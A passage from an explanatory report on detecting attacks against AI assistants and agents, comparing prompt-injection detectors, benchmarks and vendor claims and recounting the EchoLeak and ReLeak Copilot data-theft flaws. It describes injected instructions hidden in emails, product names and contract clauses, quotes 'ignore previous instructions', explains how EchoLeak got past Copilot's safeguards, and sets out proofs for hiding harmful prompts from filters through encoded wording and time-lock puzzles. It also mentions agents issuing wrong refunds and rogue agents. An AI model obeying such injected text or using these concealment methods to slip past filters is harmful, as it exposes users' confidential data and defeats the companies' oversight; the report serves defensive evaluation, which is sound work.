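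Poor detection and reporting therefore probably explain part of the gap for prompt injection, and good defences may explain some of the rest. The data can't rule out that successful injections are still uncommon. The risk may well be small for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours. But the low count is a weak reason to trust an agent that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds, since anyone can attempt an injection by sending it one email.

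### MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, so a security team can use it to follow an attack from start to finish. Suppose an outsider wants the shop's customer list. The attacker first finds out which assistant the shop uses, which ATLAS calls reconnaissance. The attacker then emails a hidden instruction, a form of prompt injection, which ATLAS lists under execution. Getting the list out of the company is exfiltration. ATLAS lists jailbreaks separately, under gaining privileges and evading defences.

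NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. For generative AI, it lists four goals: making a system unavailable, undermining its integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. The false line about a refund undermines integrity, an instruction to send out the customer list compromises privacy, and a jailbreak that produces a fake bank message enables misuse.

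NIST also separates attacks by the user from indirect prompt injection. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers both, because it includes input from legitimate users as well as attackers. NIST's division is more useful to a company choosing a filter. The shop can suspend the account of a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its chatbot, but it shouldn't suspend the employee who opened the customer's email, because that employee is a victim of the attack.

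Both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy start with an attacker, so neither has a natural place for an employee who pastes meeting notes into ChatGPT or an agent that refunds every customer by mistake. They also don't fit an insider who uses a chatbot to steal the customer list, because the insider isn't attacking an AI system. That case fits better in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general.

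OWASP's list covers accidents as well as attacks. Its entry on sensitive information disclosure includes users who enter confidential data by mistake, and two other risks on the list, excessive agency and misinformation, can cause harm without an attacker. The 2026 edition links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and two NIST documents on managing AI risks, but not to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

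### One product or several

The best argument for a single product is that it can stop some kinds of harm without identifying the cause. The customer list might be leaving the furniture shop because an employee was careless, an insider was stealing it, the assistant was following a hidden instruction to send it, or an agent misinterpreted its task. If all four transfers go through the same gateway, one DLP rule can block them.

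A shared log also helps when an attack has several steps. A strange question to a chatbot and an unusual upload an hour later may each look trivial to someone who sees only one of them. In the sample from Shifat and colleagues, 37 of the 100 advisories involved more than one OWASP risk. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that attackers increasingly explore a system's tools and the limits of its filters before they attack, so catching the early probing matters. Meiri's article promotes the network company Akamai's firewall for AI, but the argument is reasonable.

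The argument for one product is a much weaker argument for one combined score. Suppose the shop's filter records 90 pasted card numbers and 2 injections in March, then 50 and 10 in April. The total falls from 92 to 60, so a manager who looks only at the total will think things have improved, even though injections have increased fivefold.

A combined score for each employee could be worse, because it might count attacks against the employee as misconduct. Someone in customer service who opens hundreds of emails from strangers may trigger more injection alerts than anyone else, while a careful insider who uses the assistant only to search permitted files might trigger none.

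The people who need to act also differ. A careless employee may need a short explanation and a better tool. Investigators looking into an insider may not want a pop-up to warn the suspect. After a prompt injection, someone should remove the injected text and check who else received it. If an agent oversteps, its developer has to find out why, and the company may need to cut off the agent's access in the meantime. An alert labeled only "high AI risk" leaves the security team to work out which threat it faces.

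A product can also seem more complete than it is when its maker compares it with the whole OWASP list, so a buyer should ask what it does about each risk. A text filter can look for injections and personal data, but it can't repair a faulty software component, and supply chain problems were the most common risk in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled. An AI gateway can address unbounded consumption by imposing spending limits, but this has little to do with detecting harmful text.

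So it makes sense for a company to use the same inspection point and log for these threats, but to keep the findings separate. For each alert, the furniture shop could record where the text came from, what the user asked for, what the system was about to do and where the data was going. It can mark the cause as unknown until somebody investigates, because an employee who appears to be leaking the customer list may only have opened a malicious email.

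## How accurate are the detectors when tested?

When Check Point (2025) announced that it would buy Lakera, it said that Lakera's filter catches more than 98% of attacks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless texts. It did not name the test behind these figures. Even if both figures are right, a customer can't work out from them alone what share of the filter's alerts will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the customer's traffic that is attacks.

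### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company sends a million texts through a filter, and 100 of them contain an attack. A filter with a true-positive rate of 98% flags 98 of the attacks. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless texts, so only about one alert in 52 is real. If an analyst needs three minutes to check each alert, finding the 98 attacks takes about 255 hours.

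The same filter looks much better when attacks are common:

| Attacks per million texts | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | About 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 490,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |

Test sets often resemble the last row. For example, exactly half the texts are attacks in the three outside test sets that Akinrele and Gowda used.

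For the company in the first row, catching every attack would add only two true alerts, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 2,500 false ones. Some researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate first, often at 1%, and then measure how many attacks a detector catches.

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the filter does next. An employee who can click past a warning loses a few seconds, but an agent working overnight may stop.

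### False alarms during an agent's task

An agent may read 20 tool outputs in one task, such as emails, order records and confirmations. If the filter checks each output and stops the task at the first alert, small error rates build up, as they do across the segments of a long contract. With a false-positive rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1% and *k* = 20, the filter would stop about 18% of harmless tasks. At a rate of 0.5%, the upper limit in Check Point's claim, it would still stop almost 10%.

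The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they are rarely fully independent. A detector that mistakes one tool's confirmation message for an attack will probably do so every time. Fewer tasks may then fail overall than the formula predicts, but every task that needs that tool will fail.

### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen detectors in this position, along with two small language models acting as judges. Anyone can download the detectors, though some require accepting a licence.

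Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Some real emails and web pages might already contain injections, so Liu used two benchmarks that simulate an agent's work. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench has customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without planting an attack or using a language model, and recorded the outputs. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

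To create the attacks, Liu planted instructions in the simulated data, reran the same calls and compared the results with the clean versions. Any output that differed contained an injection. In τ-bench, Liu put the instructions in product names, which an outside seller on a marketplace could write. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with and without planted instructions.

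The table shows selected results. The first column of figures uses each detector's default threshold. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
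| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller model | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama judge | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
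| Qwen judge | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

PIGuard has by far the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. This matters because people had chosen detectors based on their BIPIA results. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, for example, compared open detectors on BIPIA and, as Liu notes, judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection.

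PIGuard catches about 73% of the AgentDojo attacks at its default threshold, but it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Raising the threshold enough to fix this makes it miss nearly all the attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 73% detection rate without mentioning the false positives.

Protect AI's classifier, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. Tasks had an average of 3.5 outputs each, so if errors were independent, false alarms would stop about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. The same calculation also gives about 71% for PIGuard, but the measured figure was 59.8%. Differences in task length explain some of the gap, and PIGuard's false alarms may also have clustered in certain tasks.

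A company could not have predicted these false alarms by testing the detectors on ordinary documents. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the tool outputs in τ-bench. Tool outputs are often short records full of field names and brackets, and some detectors react to that format. When Liu removed the field names from the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many attacks.

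Detectors that raised fewer false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise fewer on the other. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For false alarms, τ was 0.67. For attacks caught, it was only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. So a buyer can learn something about a detector's false alarms from its results on another company's agent, but much less about how well it catches attacks.

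### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in it. These included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails. The 95.1% comes only from the test half, and none of that half's attacks were in the training data, so PIGuard had not memorised them. But it had been trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way.

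Another comparison suggests that the text around an attack affects detection more than the attack's own wording. Liu took the attacks planted in τ-bench from a collection of 62, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of them as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the outputs containing other attacks.

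Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant sources of its training data and found no attack text from any of the benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed some paraphrases.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data. This explanation fits the results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but it fits the other detectors less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent data but caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught most of them. Only two of the fifteen developers published enough data for an audit, so the explanation is plausible but has had little testing.

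Overlap between training and test data is probably common. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen filters for harmful prompts and attacks, discloses that the training data for one of the models covered at least 27.1% of a Russian-language injection test. Comparisons that disclose no overlap may have just as much, because their developers may not have checked for it.

Even the best detectors in Liu's study missed most attacks of some kinds. For example, the BIPIA benchmark includes instructions to carry out a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%. The detection rates are also probably higher than a company would get. The benchmarks were simulations with attacks from fixed lists, and Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which a company could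 not do.

### How results change with the test set

Akinrele and Gowda found a similar instability in May 2026 with detectors they trained themselves. One was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, the type of encoder behind many commercial and open detectors. They gave it 694 training texts and then tested it on new texts from the same sources and on three outside collections. These are its average detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

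| Test set | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| New texts from the training sources | 74% |
| Harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions | 34% |
| Injections mixed with harmless texts that sound like attacks | 35% |
| A general prompt-injection benchmark | 10% |

The first figure is the least reliable because that test set had only 40 harmless texts. A single false alarm would make the rate 2.5%, so a rate of 1% there means no false alarms.

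A much simpler model, which only counted words and pairs of words, had the best overall score on the test with harmless texts that sound like attacks. The researchers suspect that the attacks in that collection use distinctive vocabulary, so the score may reflect the collection more than the model's ability. On the same test, the scanner in LLM Guard, which uses ProtectAI v2, caught none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%. Yet on the general injection benchmark, it caught more attacks than the researchers' leading models at both rates.

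The training set was small, and a vendor with millions of examples could probably build a better detector. But the main result doesn't depend on that. If the furniture shop had picked the winner of any one of these tests, it might have bought the wrong detector for its own emails.

### Frontier models on legal contracts

Contracts are hard for detectors because they are full of legitimate orders about what someone shall or shall not do. In November 2026, Heimann and colleagues tested eleven small detectors on 683 contracts from their company and 510 public ones. They also inserted their own attacks, such as a clause telling any AI reviewer to record that the contract contains no service guarantees. This table covers the company's contracts.

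| Detector | Harmless contracts flagged at the default setting | Attacks caught with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 15.4% | 38.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 1.0% | 21.3% |

Horizon-Labs had no false alarms on the AgentDojo outputs, but wrongly flagged about one in seven of these contracts. A list of five search patterns, which the researchers wrote from well-known attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", caught 22.2% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the harmless contracts. Most of the specialised detectors did no better than this list at this task.

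Large general-purpose models did far better. A two-step system, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed Claude Haiku 4.5's alerts, caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms. Haiku alone flagged 80% of contracts that contained a harmless note asking AI reviewers to mention the effective date, but this fell to zero when Opus checked its alerts. The Opus review added about $2 to the cost of checking 10,000 contracts.

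The language models also caught some attacks that every small detector missed. These attacks used claims rather than instructions, such as a claim that lawyers for both sides had already approved a section.

Opus's perfect false-positive score needs some caution. The researchers planted their attacks in 60 contracts per collection, and Haiku's reported false-positive rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60. Zero errors in *n* trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to roughly 3/*n*, so if Opus was also tested on only 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as about 5%. The study also didn't measure delay, which matters much more for a chatbot than for contract review.

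The two judges in Liu's study caught only 54% to 78% of the attacks on agents, but they were much smaller models with a general prompt. Heimann and colleagues used far more capable models and told them exactly what manipulation of a contract review looks like. The evidence therefore favours a capable model with a specific prompt, but it doesn't show that any language model with any prompt will beat a classifier.

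### Commercial filters

Liu, Akinrele and Gowda, and Heimann and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, not vendors' commercial services. ProtectAI v2 stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks, but that is not a result for Prisma AIRS, the paid product from Protect AI's owner, Palo Alto Networks. Prisma AIRS may use newer models, more training data and extra rules, but without a test there is no basis for assuming it is better.

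*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera's, under the same conditions. None of the three researchers works for a filter vendor. On two public collections of prompt injections, Lakera Guard at its default settings caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. The detection rate is close to Check Point's claim, but the false-positive rate is almost 30 times the advertised maximum.

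Lakera's filter caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but had a false-positive rate of 81.9%. The rate is so high because Waibl and colleagues wrapped ordinary requests in jailbreak language and labelled them harmless based on the request alone. For example, a visitor might tell the furniture shop's chatbot that it is now an AI without rules and ask how to clean an oak table. *BELLS-O* would count flagging this message as a false alarm, though many shops would want to know that somebody had tried it. The filter was reacting to the jailbreak language, so the 81.9% is not an estimate for normal conversations.

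Calibration may explain some of the remaining gap. Lakera advertises false-positive rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2% in its product literature. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a rival filter, these rates come from Lakera's internal benchmark, with settings tuned for each customer. Customers who get this tuning may see far fewer false alarms than Waibl and colleagues did, but they cannot expect the advertised rates before the filter is tuned to their traffic.

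PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks in *BELLS-O*'s injection tests, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The same detector would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. General-purpose language models caught at most 69.2% of the injections, but *BELLS-O* had asked them to look for harmful requests, not injections, and notes that a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

When detecting jailbreaks, the general-purpose models raised fewer false alarms, with a median false-positive rate of 14.2% compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. However, they were slower, and the closed models from leading laboratories cost ten to a hundred times more.

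Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters built into several AI platforms and also found that their effectiveness varied widely. Harmless requests to review code often caused false alarms. Palo Alto sells a competing filter, so it has a reason to look for such weaknesses, but the finding about code review is plausible because these requests contain many of the words that appear in attacks.

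### Harmful content

Results for harmful content are better, at least on clear cases. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the specialised model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, though by the 3/*n* rule its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1%. The best general-purpose models caught about as many harmful prompts but took two to four times as long.

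The researchers deliberately left out borderline texts. Their test would exclude the furniture shop customer's message that she could have strangled the delivery driver, although moderation filters are most likely to misjudge such sentences. *TRACE* (2026) reports weaker results for 18 moderation models. PolyGuard-8B, which the paper singles out for its low error rates on prompts, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Another PolyGuard model had a false-positive rate below 1% on prompts in *BELLS-O*.

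Waibl and colleagues also found a subtle way for a test to favour one model. They had used a Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and a different Mistral model came first by a wide margin, scoring about 97%. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The detector had probably picked up on the writing style of the related model. A vendor that uses one model family both to build its detector and to write its test could inflate its score in the same way without noticing.

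### Who tests the products

Vendors' own tests are the easiest to find but the hardest to interpret, because the vendor picks the texts, the threshold and the competitors, and can withhold bad results. According to Waibl and colleagues, a public index by Guardrails AI compared 24 systems and listed the company's own products first in most categories. A company can get such a result honestly if it builds its product and its test around the same idea of what matters.

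Tests by commercial laboratories are somewhat more independent than vendors' own tests. F5 (2026) reports that its filter blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a test by the laboratory SecureIQLab, including 99.33% of prompt injections. In another SecureIQLab test, the filter and F5's web application firewall together blocked 95% of prompt injections. F5 gives no false-positive rate for the filter, and a filter that blocked every text would have scored 100%. F5 also doesn't say who paid for the tests.

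In the second test, F5's web application firewall stopped only 19% of the attacks on language models without the AI filter and 97% with it. This supports the view that ordinary web firewalls miss most such attacks, although the result comes from a company that sells the filter.

SecureIQLab describes 32 test scenarios, of which 24 are attacks and 8 measure false alarms by checking whether the product blocks legitimate use. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) covers indirect injection, leaks of personal and payment data, and attacks through a company's document search, but not standalone firewalls for agents. It also has sections on vendor review, disputes, funding and opting out. Letting vendors respond can correct mistakes, but if they can also withdraw, readers need to know which ones did, because the published results may come mainly from products that did well.

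NSS Labs, another testing company, has published a method that covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks and agents' use of tools. It plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the company's white paper on such tests. All three sell filters, so their help gave them a chance to influence how a laboratory would judge their products, though it may also have made the method more realistic.

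Customers could publish their own test results, but their contracts may not let them. A licence agreement from Palo Alto Networks (2018) forbids customers from publishing any "benchmark, performance or comparison tests" that they or a contractor run on its products. The company may have changed its terms since, so buyers would need to check the current ones. Such a clause prevents people who set the product up badly from publishing misleading results. It also stops the organisations with the most realistic traffic from warning each other, and leads researchers to study mostly open models instead.

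### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the figures so far come from fixed lists of attacks, but real attackers can change their text after a failure. In an adaptive attack, they adjust it to the particular defence they face.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. Liu cites this result and therefore treats the detection rates in the October 2026 study as upper bounds. The false-positive rates are unaffected, because nobody adapts harmless tool outputs to evade detection.

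Even an unskilled attacker can benefit from persistence. If a filter catches 98% of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Independence is again doubtful, because a filter that recognises one version of an attack will probably recognise similar ones. A company can also suspend an account after the tenth attempt. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts have a better than 2% chance of success.

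A score of 98% on a fixed list is still useful, because many attackers copy old prompts from the internet and a filter that stops those blocks many nuisance attacks. But the score doesn't measure how well the filter would stop someone targeting a particular company.

### What a buyer's own test should contain

Since results transfer so poorly between test sets, a company has to test a filter on its own texts. The furniture shop could do this in about a week, before signing a contract:

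1. **Collect harmless texts from each application.** The shop takes a few thousand old customer emails, plus the records its refund agent reads. Liu's method works here too: run harmless tasks on a test copy of the system and save what the tools return. Somebody should read every old email that the filter flags, because a few may turn out to be real attacks.
2. **Add harmless texts that look suspicious.** A customer might write "please ignore my last message", and the IT team might forward a newsletter about prompt injection. These are the texts on which LLM Guard's scanner did worst.
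3. **Plant attacks where an attacker would put them.** An instruction typed into an empty box tests very little. The shop should hide some in long complaints, order notes and product names. Some should make the agent act, some should change a summary, like the polite line about a promised refund, and some should start an unrelated task.
4. **Write new attacks.** The vendor may have trained on the public ones. The shop should also ask which benchmarks the vendor used in training.
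5. **Choose the threshold on one half of the texts and measure on the other.** The shop first decides how many false alarms it can live with. If it wants to confirm a rate below 0.5%, it needs at least 600 harmless texts without a single false alarm, and more if there are any.
6. **Let someone attack the filter.** A tester who can see which attempts fail and try again will give a more realistic result than any list.

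The shop should then convert the percentages into numbers its managers can judge: alerts per day, harmless tasks stopped per week, seconds of delay and the monthly bill. If the refund agent handles 200 complaints a day and reads 20 tool outputs for each, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% per output would stop about 19 refunds a day. The shop may decide to let the filter raise an alert in such cases without stopping the agent.

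A detector's accuracy can change when the vendor updates it. Heimann and colleagues found that the first version of Protect AI's classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of their company's contracts and the second version 60.6%. A customer that tested the first version and then installed the update automatically could have had most of its contracts blocked. Customers should keep their test texts, rerun them after every update and make sure they can return to the previous version.

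## What can a filter at the boundary not see or not stop?

Test results don't show whether better detectors will eventually catch the attacks that current ones miss. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks detectors may never catch every prompt injection attack.

### Data and instructions

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gave the agency's reasons in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. He had noticed that many security professionals expect prompt injection to have the same kind of fix as SQL injection.

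Suppose the furniture shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname. A careless developer might build the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types, so a visitor who types database code can get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database only compares whatever the visitor typed with the surnames in its records.

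A language model has no such separate slot for data. It receives the employee's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or run a detector. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

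David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have. For example, a customer can't open a shop's customer list, but the shop's AI assistant can, so a line in her email could get the assistant to send her the list. In ordinary software, a developer can fix this by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. An assistant has to infer that from text the attacker partly wrote, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

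The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is. It applies equally to a model that follows one injected instruction in ten and a model that follows one in a million. Companies already accept a similar risk when they let staff read email, because people don't have a separate slot for data either, which is partly why phishing works.

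It also matters less for DLP. An attacker can disguise a card number, but can't write instructions that make the Luhn check ignore one. Such instructions can work on a language model acting as judge.

David C's main point for buyers is that no product or appliance can entirely remove the risk of prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C accepts that some products reduce the risk, but advises caution about any vendor that claims to stop prompt injection.

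SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had added databases without protecting them, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating this mistake with AI.

### What researchers have proved about filters

Computer scientists have also proved that certain kinds of filter cannot exist. How much each proof matters to a customer depends on its assumptions.

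*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge a text by its meaning. It first considers programs, because models can write code. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no filter can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also rules out only a filter that is right every time. Antivirus software has the same limit and is still useful, and a filter can always block programs it can't verify, though this causes more false alarms.

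Their other main result covers answers of limited length, so it is closer to real products. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, but the filter doesn't.
- A forbidden message is still forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it.

Suppose the furniture shop tells its chatbot the minimum price for a wardrobe and forbids it to reveal that figure. A customer asks the chatbot to reply "It comes in oak" if the minimum is below $300 and "It comes in pine" if it isn't. A filter that checks only the answers receives a harmless sentence about wood. Nine such questions are enough to identify the minimum among 512 possible prices.

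Any permitted sentence could stand for a forbidden one in this way, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter required to stop every forbidden message must block either everything or nothing.

However, a filter that also checks the prompt would see the customer's odd request and could flag it. According to the paper, its strict result doesn't cover such filters, or methods that examine a model's internal workings. The paper also noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes when applying complicated codes, unless they could run programs. That is less of a limitation now that assistants such as Copilot can run code.

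A user can also get past the filter without a code by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. An insider at the shop could ask about one supplier's prices each day until they had the whole price list. To catch this, the filter would need a record of all the insider's requests and some basis for connecting them. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which may be the hard part.

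Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, started from the fact that a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. Their main proof hides a harmful prompt inside a harmless one:

1. People can word a harmless prompt in many ways. It might begin with "Hi" or "Hello" and end with "Thanks" or "Cheers". Each choice can carry one bit of information, so a long prompt can carry a hidden message.
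2. The attacker encrypts the harmful prompt. The result looks like random bits, so a prompt worded to match those bits looks like any other harmless prompt.
3. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The attacker hides the puzzle in the wording too.
4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

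The puzzle is to calculate *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. In a toy version with *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer.

The attacker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can take a shortcut. Exponents that differ by a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 give the same answer. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and a large *t*, the shortcut saves a great deal of work. The proof assumes that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without knowing the primes.

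Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is an attacker and a model that together defeat every filter that runs much faster than the model. But the model in the proof searches the wording of its prompts for puzzles and follows any instructions it finds, behaviour they admit may be contrived. The proof therefore rules out a fast filter that makes every untrusted model safe, but it doesn't show that a particular filter fails with an ordinary commercial model. It is probably most relevant to a company that downloads a model somebody may have tampered with.

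The paper also shows that even much slower filters fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key. Filters that reword prompts fail too, as long as the hidden message survives the rewording. Another proof covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing time than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm and a model that were both constructed for it.

Ball and colleagues defend such artificial examples by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used one to steal over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum. The warning is fair, but their conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety goes beyond what the theorems prove.

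A simpler version of the problem needs no cryptography. A large model may be able to decode a simple cipher, or process a language its small detector wasn't trained on, which leaves the detector checking text it can't interpret.

### What the application is supposed to do

Even a filter with unlimited computing power would need information about what counts as normal. Suppose the shop's refund agent sends $900 to a customer's card after she returns a $90 chair. The instruction to the payment system may look the same as a correct refund for a $900 wardrobe.

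Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, conceded this in November 2026. Alspach reported that he said of other companies' applications, "I don't know how it's supposed to behave because I didn't train it." He had been discussing the year's incidents with rogue agents, which he said showed how hard it is to anticipate everything an agent might do.

The admission is notable because Palo Alto sells a filter for other companies' applications. But Arora was announcing the purchase of Applied Compute, and the argument helps justify the price. He also conflates knowing what an application should do with knowing how to train a model. The shop's managers know when a refund is correct and can write the rules down, even though they have never trained a model. A team that trains both an application and its supervisor might also give both the same blind spot.

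Companies can therefore partly fix the problem of missing context by having the application send the filter the user's request, the source of each text and the relevant order record. This can make a large difference, as correct source tags did for one detector in Liu's tests. But somebody has to do this work for every application, and a central filter was attractive partly because it avoided such work.

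### EchoLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft's own safeguards for Copilot should have had more context than an outside filter because they were part of the same platform. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way past them and reported it to Microsoft. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711.

An attacker only had to send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could send confidential data from the employee's emails and files to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the safeguards that failed:

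| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Catch text that tries to instruct Copilot | The instructions read like a normal request to the employee |
| Link removal | Take outside links out of Copilot's answers | It didn't recognise one way of writing a link |
| List of approved domains | Stop the chat window from contacting unknown servers | It allowed a Microsoft service that could contact them on the window's behalf |

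Only the classifier had to judge what the email meant, while the other two safeguards were fixed rules with gaps. Microsoft could close those particular gaps, but it can't fix the classifier the same way because nobody can list every way of phrasing an instruction.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim Labs (2025), Aim Security's research team, knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

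Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. But researchers carried it out, and neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any real victims. It was not the first such flaw in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 that also began with an email but needed the employee to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

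The software developer Simon Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He expects them wherever a system combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025).

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data through Copilot with a single email and no clicks. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three.

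| How the data got out | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |
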